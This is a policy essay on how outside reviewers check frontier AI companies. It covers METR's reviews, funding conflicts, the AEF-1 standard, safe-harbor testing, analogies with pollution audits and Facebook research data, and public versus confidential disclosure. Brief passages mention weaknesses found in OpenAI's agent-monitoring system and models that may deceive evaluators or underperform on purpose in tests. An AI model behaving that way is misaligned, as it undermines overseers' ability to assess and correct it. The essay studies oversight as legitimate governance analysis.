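The critics seem right about the scope and less so about the findings. The reviewers decided how to analyze the material they had, and their answers to the seven questions are good evidence. Their report does not provide evidence on the questions they could not ask. The report also does not confirm OpenAI's own report on the incident, because the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and the terms of the review excluded checking it.

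The review does not appear to have ended METR's relationship with OpenAI. In October, METR published another study, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But this is one company and one reviewer, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have reacted to a harsher report.

### Who pays the reviewers

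METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors, with some support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees. But it did accept free computing for the Hugging Face review, worth about $400,000 over six days.

METR could probably have paid that bill. Donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the credits came to less than 1% of that. The other help OpenAI provided would have been much harder to replace, because even a well-funded reviewer would need the company's permission for it. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the limit on how much text the reviewers could process per minute to ten times its initial level. It had also switched off filters that had blocked their work because the transcripts were about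 hacking.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Donations can stop, and few evaluators attract as many as METR. A company can also pay for an evaluation without controlling the results, as Epoch AI's agreement with xAI showed. But an evaluator that depends on one client for most of its income may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about that client.

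A company can also pay for a test instead of paying the people who run it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to much of it, which raises the risk of contamination. The usual safeguard is to keep some problems hidden from the funder and compare its model's scores on those problems with its scores on the rest.

This works only if there are enough hidden problems. Suppose the funder can see 250 of 300 problems, and its model solves 25% of those but only 15% of the 50 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

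√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.15 × 0.85/50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

The 10-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be luck. If the hidden problems also numbered 250, the standard error would be about 3.6 points and the same gap would be much stronger evidence.

### A shared fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An assessor could then publish unfavorable findings about a company without risking that company's fees.

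Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum standards for assessors. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to move on after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

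The proposal also deals with conflicts of interest that a fund alone would not remove. Assessors may own shares in a company they once worked for, or hope to work for one they are reviewing. Rotating assessors could be difficult because few organizations can do this work and a new assessor would need time to learn a company's systems.

A shared fund would do less about access. METR takes no fees from OpenAI, yet it worried about discouraging future invitations when it edited its report. A fund would stop a company from choosing an assessor by paying for one. But the company could still limit the assessor to six days and seven questions, unless the rules also required the company to provide models, data and staff time.

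### AEF-1

In 2025, a group of evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, tried to set out what an outside evaluation needs to be called independent. The full title of their standard, AEF-1, refers to "minimum operating conditions". METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's launch, lists speakers from METR, the RAND Corporation and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, among others.

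Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarize its main conditions:

- **Access.** Evaluators can at least put whatever questions they like to the model, and ideally can study its internals.
- **Resources.** They have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Analytic autonomy.** They control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results.
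- **Transparency.** They explain their methods.

The Hugging Face review investigated past events, so a standard for evaluations fits it imperfectly, but the comparison is still useful. The reviewers had plenty of computing power and explained their methods at length. They could not question the main model, had little time, did not control the scope, and only partly controlled the presentation.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. To assess whether an evaluator could keep working independently, Adan and colleagues also asked who owns the computers, data and model access that the work depends on, and whether the owner can take them away. In their scheme, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant while the funding lasts but only partly controls free credits from a company, and METR has both kinds of support.

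One study assessed how independent evaluators were in 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Kenya's researchers influenced the questions but may not have been able to repeat the evaluation on their own. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the work but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent.

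AEF-1 gives evaluators a common list of minimum terms to cite in negotiations, and gives readers a way to compare reviews. But it cannot force a company to allow an outside review. If every evaluator refused terms below the minimum, companies might offer better ones, or might stop inviting evaluators.

### Testing without permission

A researcher who buys an ordinary account can choose the questions and publish the answers without the company's permission. But some tests look like misuse. To check a claim that a model will not help make a biological weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, probably many times and in many ways. The company may close the account, and the researcher may then lose access to all of the company's models. The researcher could also face legal threats for breaking the terms of service.

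The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, in which a company promises not to punish good-faith testing by researchers who follow certain rules. The legal part is a promise not to sue. The technical part protects the researcher's access, for example by requiring the company to restore an account that its automatic filters closed by mistake. To qualify, a researcher might have to avoid harming other people, protect private data and report serious flaws to the company before publishing them.

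*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection of this kind and that developers' policies often discouraged outside testing. The brief urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

Many companies already invite outsiders to look for security flaws in their software and pay for what they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where the security-policy specialist Harley Geiger said that existing legal protections for security testing did not clearly cover tests for other problems, such as discrimination or harmful answers. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that there was no settled procedure for reporting flaws in AI models.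 If a flaw affects every product built on a model, it is not clear whom the researcher should tell.

A company's promise not to take action against researchers does not bind prosecutors or third parties, such as the owner of a website that a model damaged during a test. A law could protect researchers more broadly, but it would have to define good faith carefully enough that criminals could not gain protection by claiming to be researchers.

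Academics would gain more from a safe harbor than METR would, because METR usually works with a company's consent. With one, academics could test a released model aggressively and publish the results without an agreement that a company could later decline to renew. But it would not help them check claims about internal models.

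## Vetted access and paid auditing in other fields

Anyone who checks a company's internal models has to accept terms set by someone else. Auditors and researchers in other fields have long worked under similar terms. Pollution auditors in India were paid by the factories they inspected, and social scientists studied Facebook using data that Facebook had prepared. In both cases, others later measured some of the resulting errors.

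### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could revoke its certificate for false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

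Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
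3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at factories under the old rules, where auditors did not expect a check. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

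| | Factory hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

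About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also had lower emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). The fall was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air sound firmer than it was.

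The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the board punished them most. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed factories' behavior mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

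Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat made random assignment a statewide policy in 2015, with software that matches auditors to factories.

The proposed shared fund for AI assessors would copy Gujarat's central pool. The experiment supports that idea, and the failure of the old rules suggests that rotating assessors is not enough. Spot checks would probably help too. If engineers have a one in five chance of remeasuring each reading, there is an 89% chance that they will check at least one of ten falsified readings.

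A spot check works best when two honest teams should get nearly the same number, as when they measure a smokestack's emissions. AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model even when they are honest, as the repeat of Meta's cyber tests showed. A bonus for agreeing with a second team could encourage both teams to use the same weak methods. In AI, spot checks seem more useful for narrower questions, such as whether the evaluator ran the reported tests on the model version it named.

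Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, so the suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit was easy to see. But there are only a few frontier developers. When one of them estimates its research speed-up at just below its own warning line, as Anthropic privately did in August 2026, nobody can tell from that one number whether the estimate is biased.

### The missing half of Facebook's American users

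In Gujarat, the auditors at least took their own measurements. Academics who study social media often have to rely on the company's.

Social Science One, a research consortium, gave approved academics a set of Facebook data. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, reported that it contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses shared on the site. Researchers could see how often users had viewed, clicked on and shared each link, broken down by country, age, political leaning and other traits. They used the data for about two years to study how false information spreads.

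In August 2021, Facebook published figures on its most popular posts. According to Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared these figures with the restricted data and found that they did not match. Facebook then admitted that it had left about half of its US users out of the restricted data. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that the data covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

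Facebook apologized and began correcting the data. Researchers said they had lost months of work, and one reportedly worried that the company was undermining them on purpose. However, in the one study with a full published comparison, the error had made Facebook look worse. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reported that their estimate of the share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% with the original data to 7% with the corrected data.

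Even 7% was much too high, because the dataset included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely to reach that threshold. In a representative sample of users, the figure was 2.5%. The 100-share rule therefore distorted this estimate more than the missing users did. Researchers could measure the rule's effect and allow for it because Facebook had disclosed the rule, but they couldn't allow for the missing users until Giglietto noticed the mismatch.

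The researchers vetted by Facebook and Social Science One had no good way to check the data. Cody Buntain, who used it, said afterwards that researchers should have demanded more effort to show that it was valid. Giglietto could find the error because he had public figures that overlapped with the private ones.

A reviewer at an AI company could use the same method. If the company provides scores for ten models and sells access to seven of them, the reviewer can repeat some of the tests on those seven. A mismatch would cast doubt on the other three scores, but a match would be weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the company could have treated its internal models differently. METR did something similar at OpenAI when it compared the transcripts it received with a separate record of the agents' messages.

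### "Independence by permission"

Meta, Facebook's parent company, cooperated much more closely with another group of academics. They ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, for example by changing what consenting users saw in their feeds. They had the final say over the methods and the text of the papers. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described them as having "full operational and intellectual independence".

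The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. Interviewed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner stood by his published verdict that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but was "independence by permission" and should not be a model for others.

Only Meta's staff could handle the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner could not tell whether this was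 a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. METR's questionnaires at AI companies have the same weakness.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platform, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. Those experiments were also the quickest to analyze, which was a legitimate reason to start with them, and the academics agreed. But the first headlines suited Meta, and Meta executive Nick Clegg described the results in terms that Wagner and the journal *Science* thought went too far.

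### The feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first papers, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Untrustworthy content made up a 41% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims about the election. The paper on the experiment had not reported these changes. Using the Social Science One data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around that time.

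As a rough calculation, suppose the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed. If they applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.59/0.76 ≈ 0.78), instead of 41% lower. If they applied only from election day, November 3, it would have been about 32% lower. Either way, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but by a noticeably smaller margin.

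These figures are only illustrative because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the exact timing of most of the changes is not public. A surge of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. The original researchers said their conclusions still held and that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. They also said their paper had acknowledged that changes to the algorithm could affect the interpretation. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

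The original result fairly describes Facebook in late 2020, but many readers took it to describe Facebook in general. A dated log of changes to the algorithm would have let the researchers analyze the weeks before and after each change separately.

AI evaluators need such a log even more, because a company can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters within weeks. But unlike the 2020 election, a test of a model can be repeated later if the company keeps an exact copy. An agreement for vetted access could require the company to keep one and let evaluators test it again.

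Speed is a bigger problem. The first four election papers came out in July 2023, 31 months after the experiment ended. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists only six papers by December 2024, out of the 17 the teams had planned. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would double eight or nine times in 31 months, so a study that took that long would describe a model hardly anyone still used.

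### A legal right to platform data

Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chair of Social Science One, responded to the missing data in 2021 by calling for regulation that would force platforms to share data securely, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The European Union adopted such a law the following year. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The process works as follows:

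1. Researchers apply for the data they need for a particular study, which must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or what the platform does about them. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
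2. They apply to the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. They can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country decides. For Meta and several other large companies, this is Ireland's media regulator.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline. It can require the researchers to work in a secure computing environment.
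5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would create significant security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
6. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days.

The biggest difference from METR's reviews is that a regulator decides who gets access. The platform can object, but it cannot choose a friendlier researcher or refuse to invite a critic back.

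Researchers could first use this process on October 29, 2025, when the EU's detailed rules took effect. By December 2026 it had been open for 13 months, less than half the time the first election papers took, so it is too early to judge it by published findings.

Enforcement began with a simpler right in the same article, which covers data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. That December it fined X €120 million for three violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Companies can evidently resist legally required access too, and researchers then depend on a regulator willing to enforce it.

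Article 40 does not give researchers a general right to test AI models. A similar law for AI could let a regulator choose the researchers and could limit the company's grounds for objecting. But researchers can apply only for something they know exists. The EU's rules therefore require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. For AI, the equivalent would be a public list of internal models, or at least a notice when a model reaches an important capability level.

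Security objections would also be stronger for AI models than for platform data. A leak of platform data can seriously harm the people it describes, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the company cannot take it back. A law for AI should therefore let most researchers test a model on the company's servers without giving them a copy.

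## Public, restricted and government-only disclosure compared

Any law on access to AI models has to settle whether companies share what they know with the public, a few approved reviewers, or only a government. In the AI Futures Project essay of April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo argued for telling the public. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task, and he expected that the first company to build it would keep it secret for some months. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

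Kokotajlo once thought that openness would do harm by setting off a race that the most reckless company might win. By 2025 he believed that companies would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also grown more worried that even well-meaning people would abuse the power a secret lead gave them. He wrote that he was not confident in his new view, and was even less confident in his particular proposals.

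### The argument for going public

The argument that outside checking requires public disclosure has four steps:

1. Developers' assessments of their own models are biased.
2. People whom nobody would have selected often find the errors.
3. Selected reviewers see too little, or cannot tell the public what they saw.
4. So disclosure must be public.

"Disclosure" can mean announcing that a model has reached a milestone, publishing the evidence, or letting outsiders use the model. Kokotajlo wanted all three. A company would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard once its models reached certain scores. It would keep an up-to-date public safety case, which its employees could criticize online without asking permission. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it was using internally. It would keep the weights secret so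 that terrorists could not get them.

### Bias in self-assessment

Few people in this debate deny that companies are biased when they judge their own models. Brundage and colleagues say a company has a conflict of interest when it wants to release a model quickly and also decides whether the model is too risky to release. Its safety staff may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Even without such pressure, close teammates can talk each other out of their doubts. But Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that companies need independent auditors, so bias alone does not show that disclosure has to be public.

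Bias also affects milestone notices, because the company decides whether its model has reached the milestone. Suppose the law had required Anthropic to announce when AI doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa notes that in August 2026 the company's private central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic could therefore honestly have made no announcement, although METR thought the pace had plausibly doubled. Outsiders would have needed the estimate and its uncertainty to see how close Anthropic was.

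### Who finds the errors

An AI company or a social network looking for an auditor would probably not have thought of Thomas Bloom, who ran a website about Erdős's problems, or Fabio Giglietto, who noticed that two sets of Facebook figures did not match. Both relied on evidence in their checking, and a bare notice that something had happened would have been little use to them.

It is hard to show that outsiders find errors more often than selected reviewers do, because a simple count of known corrections would favor the outsiders. Their corrections are usually public, whereas a company can fix a mistake that a reviewer catches in a confidential draft before anyone else sees it. Brundage and colleagues report, for example, that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed.

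Kokotajlo estimated that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and criticizing the safety cases. The range is plausible as a count of working hours. If 40 people inside a company did this work full time, ten thousand outsiders working full time would put in 250 times as many hours. Working one day in 20, they would still put in about 12 times as many.

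Extra readers can only find errors in what they can see. Ten thousand people could have studied Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold without discovering that the company privately thought it might be that high. If they had used the model, they might have found flaws in its behavior, but they would have known little about how fast Anthropic's staff were working. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore depends on developers publishing evidence and giving researchers access, and it gives little support to milestone notices on their own.

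### What selected reviewers see, and what they can say

The terms of METR's two autumn reviews show why reviewers may struggle to meet both needs. In October, when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment, the company could redact any part of the review or veto all of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only a report that the company had written.

In November METR had far more access but could not publish most of its best evidence. METR was allowed to tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Two reviews are limited evidence, but the pattern makes sense because the deeper a reviewer looks, the more of what it finds will be valuable to a rival.

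A right of veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers cannot tell how many reviews they have not seen. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and a company vetoes half of the critical ones. Of every 100 reviews, 75 would appear and 25 of them would be critical, so readers would think a third of reviews were critical.

Some of these terms are already changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work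 with independent auditors or evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before this announcement and expected future terms to differ.

Companies can largely answer the complaint that reviewers see too little by improving their contracts. The complaint that reviewers cannot share what they see is harder to answer. A confidential review can be enough for readers who are willing to trust the reviewer's judgment, but readers who want to judge for themselves need the evidence to be published.

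### The case for confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should publish more than they do, but expect confidential information to become more important to outside checks. They give four reasons:

- Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, or sell them only to certain customers, so tests of public products will reveal less.
- Criminals and governments already misuse AI. Developers may therefore publish less about their models' risks and safeguards, and they already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons.
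- Systems will become more complicated, so their final answers will reveal less about how they work.
- More capable models may deceive people or deliberately do badly in tests.

Only the point about misuse is a reason for secrecy. The others explain why checkers need more than released models and today's documents. A company could meet that need either by showing the material to an auditor or by publishing it.

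The stronger argument for auditors is that important material can be dangerous to publish. Companies in other industries already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to test their security. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The auditors would also state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse automatically if its assumptions stopped being true. For example, a finding that a model is safe because it cannot do some task would lapse when a newer model could do it.

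### Helping rivals

Anthropic describes information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. The risk of helping a rival depends on what the company discloses. A rival learns from a milestone notice that something is possible. If the rival had given a line of research a 20% chance of success, learning that another company had succeeded with it would make the expected payoff about five times as high. A notice that names only the capability is less useful, because the rival still has to guess which method worked. Evidence for the capability may reveal the method. Access to the model does not reveal the method directly, but a rival could train its own model on the answers.

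Kokotajlo replied that rivals were racing as hard as they could regardless, and that publishing safety cases and capabilities would mostly tell China things that it already knew from spying or that would not help it go faster. The second reply is reasonable for some disclosures, such as a safety case about monitoring. It is weaker for evidence about how a company speeds up its research, and his only evidence about spying was the Manhattan Project. The second reply also does not address an American company's worries about other American companies.

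Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that the commercial and geopolitical risks of disclosure are manageable. Most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the main technical measures of progress. Such openness also used to be normal. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design, data and training. Fist and Khan would make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies could not match.

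This is hard to reconcile with METR's November assessment, in which Anthropic said most of the best evidence was useful to other developers. Either the company removed more than it needed to, or its own figures reveal much more than the industry-wide measures that Fist and Khan have in mind. Readers would need to see the missing figures to tell which.

### Revealing hazards, and discouraging the search for them

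Publication can also help attackers. A description of how a safety filter fails may show people how to get past it. Even a notice without technical details may reveal where to look. When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic results, experts quickly began guessing which algorithms were weak. Kokotajlo accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner under his plan, but thought the benefits outweighed this risk. His argument seems more convincing for evidence about a model's general abilities than for a working attack, which the company can often withhold until people have fixed the weakness.

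A less obvious cost is that companies may stop looking for bad news. The 2024 proposal would require a notice when a developer first observes a major capability, so a developer that never tests for the capability never has to announce it. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a test will find something dangerous. By finding it, the company avoids a loss *L* that it would otherwise have suffered itself, but the announcement costs it *C* in delays and bad publicity. The test is worth running only if

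p(L − C) > the cost of the test

If *C* is larger than *L*, the company is better off not looking, however likely the danger is. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so *L* may be much smaller than the total harm. Confidential reporting reduces the bad publicity, but it may not reduce *C* much if the government can respond by delaying the model.

A law could expose skipped tests by requiring certain tests at fixed times and making companies list every test they ran. Companies could still run the tests badly, and weak elicitation is harder to spot than a missing test.

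### Publishing the evidence behind a review

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or refute. Nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

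This would benefit competitors as well as the public. Legal and social barriers make it hard for rival companies to exchange details privately, so their researchers learn from each other's papers and system cards. These rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a safety method and test whether it works. Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to help set safety standards, because they would gain much less than employees from moving quickly.

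She also argues that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did good work, and a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. Published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluator. This is a more direct reply to the case for confidential auditing than Kokotajlo's essay, because it applies even if the auditor has seen everything.

Cotra does not expect complete openness. METR explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face incident but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is about as good as her own. Such a reader can question METR's reasoning but cannot repeat its analysis or know what the excluded transcripts contained.

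### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious scheme as part of its AI 2040 scenario. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to regulate advanced AI together, and each needs to see what the other is doing. The plan's authors compare several levels of openness, all of which keep the models' weights secret and let ordinary people go on using advanced AI:

- **Total research transparency.** Almost all code, experiments and training runs are open to the public. The models themselves, some of the training data and a few other secrets stay inside the data centers where companies do their research. Anyone can buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models.
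- **Filtered transparency.** Researchers and computers stay inside a secure boundary, which researchers may cross. American and Chinese auditors work inside it and send out reports, with some material removed.
- **Algorithmic security.** Researchers and auditors live on the site and may not leave or send out information. The public has to trust the auditors.

Another option would be to ban large-scale AI research, which would leave no such research to disclose.

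Under total transparency, every research data center could send out only about one megabyte of data per second. At that rate, even a thief who used the whole connection would need 23 days to steal a two-terabyte model. A public database would keep a copy of everything sent out, so people would have a chance to notice the theft, but if nobody was watching, the limit would only delay it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that total transparency would spare reviewers the narrow questions and months of silence that METR had to accept. Reviewers could also see directly whether a company was following a rule, so lawmakers would not need to foresee every loophole. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful reviewers because they have the right expertise and would gain by exposing a competitor.

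The authors of Plan A made very rough guesses about how much of the progress in AI methods would leak to secret projects:

| Design | Share of progress that leaks | Gain for a secret project if methods become 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 times |

The last column is illustrative. It treats the leaked share as a share of progress on a logarithmic scale, so 67% of a tenfold gain is 10^0.67. If the guesses are about right, filtering is a poor way to keep secrets. Nearly half of the progress would still leak, mostly because researchers can remember what they have learned and take it with them. Compared with filtering, full openness would leak 20 percentage points more, and keeping everyone on the site would leak 33 points less.

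The authors prefer total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Under the closed designs, a few officials would have to decide which research was too dangerous, advised mainly by the auditors and the regulated companies. Total transparency would also give companies less reason to race, since a company gains less from a new method if everyone can copy it. But the authors concede that it might discourage research that makes a company look bad, such as tests of whether its models misbehave, because the company could not hide the results.

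The case for total transparency under Plan A depends on the treaty, which would place American and Chinese monitors in every research data center. Rivals could copy a published method but could not easily use it to race ahead. If a single company published its methods today, nothing would stop its rivals from using them to race ahead, so the argument does not support one company trying total transparency alone.

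### Letting the public use what the company uses

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* proposes a simpler way to address the gap between internal and public models, which is for companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then test any model that was helping to build the next one.

Brinton used METR's November graph to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that 1.5 points is about a month of progress, which would make the gap a little over three months. That is near the low end of Kokotajlo's 2025 guess of three to nine months. The true gap may be larger, because the graph dates each internal model from when most employees could use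 it, and a few would have had it earlier.

The rule would give everyone black-box access without making the company explain its methods. But it could push a company to release a dangerous model just to keep using it. If the company added safeguards to the public version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, outsiders and staff would again have different models. The rule also would not help anyone check how much AI was speeding up the research, because that requires the company's internal records.

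### Reporting only to government

A government can receive secrets that a company would never publish, and can order changes as well as criticize. Officials can also compare reports from several companies. But a report to government is still a self-assessment until somebody checks it, and checking takes skilled staff.

Fist and Khan think the United States does not yet have enough of them. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year. Donors promised METR nearly that much in six months. Fist and Khan also cite an earlier recommendation that CAISI have 184 staff, and they would place some of its employees inside AI companies.

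Kokotajlo objects that officials have interests too. He expected the White House to bring in few outside experts, since each could leak. If a president had agreed to keep a project secret and an employee exposed it, the president might also treat that employee as a traitor. A government that wants to use a model in a war may not be the best judge of whether the model is safe. Confidential reports would still have some use, but the public would be trusting officials where it now trusts companies.

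### Who could check what

The designs differ most in how they handle claims that are hard for outsiders to check. The next table assumes that each design works as intended and that the checkers are competent.

| Design | The model can do something | The model cannot do something | The model got a certain score | AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous public notice | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
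| Redacted public report, full version for reviewers | Reviewers | Reviewers who can also test the model | Reviewers who can also test the model | Reviewers with internal records |
| Published evidence, no access to the model | Anyone, if the evidence includes the result | Readers can check the reasoning only | Readers can check the reasoning and arithmetic | Readers can check the reasoning only |
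| Supervised access for ten thousand researchers | Those researchers | Those researchers, within the limits of their access | Those researchers, if they have the questions | Nobody |
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Anyone who can pay for the tests | Anyone who can pay for the tests | Anyone, but only as an estimate |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors, and some readers of their reports | Auditors | Auditors | Auditors |
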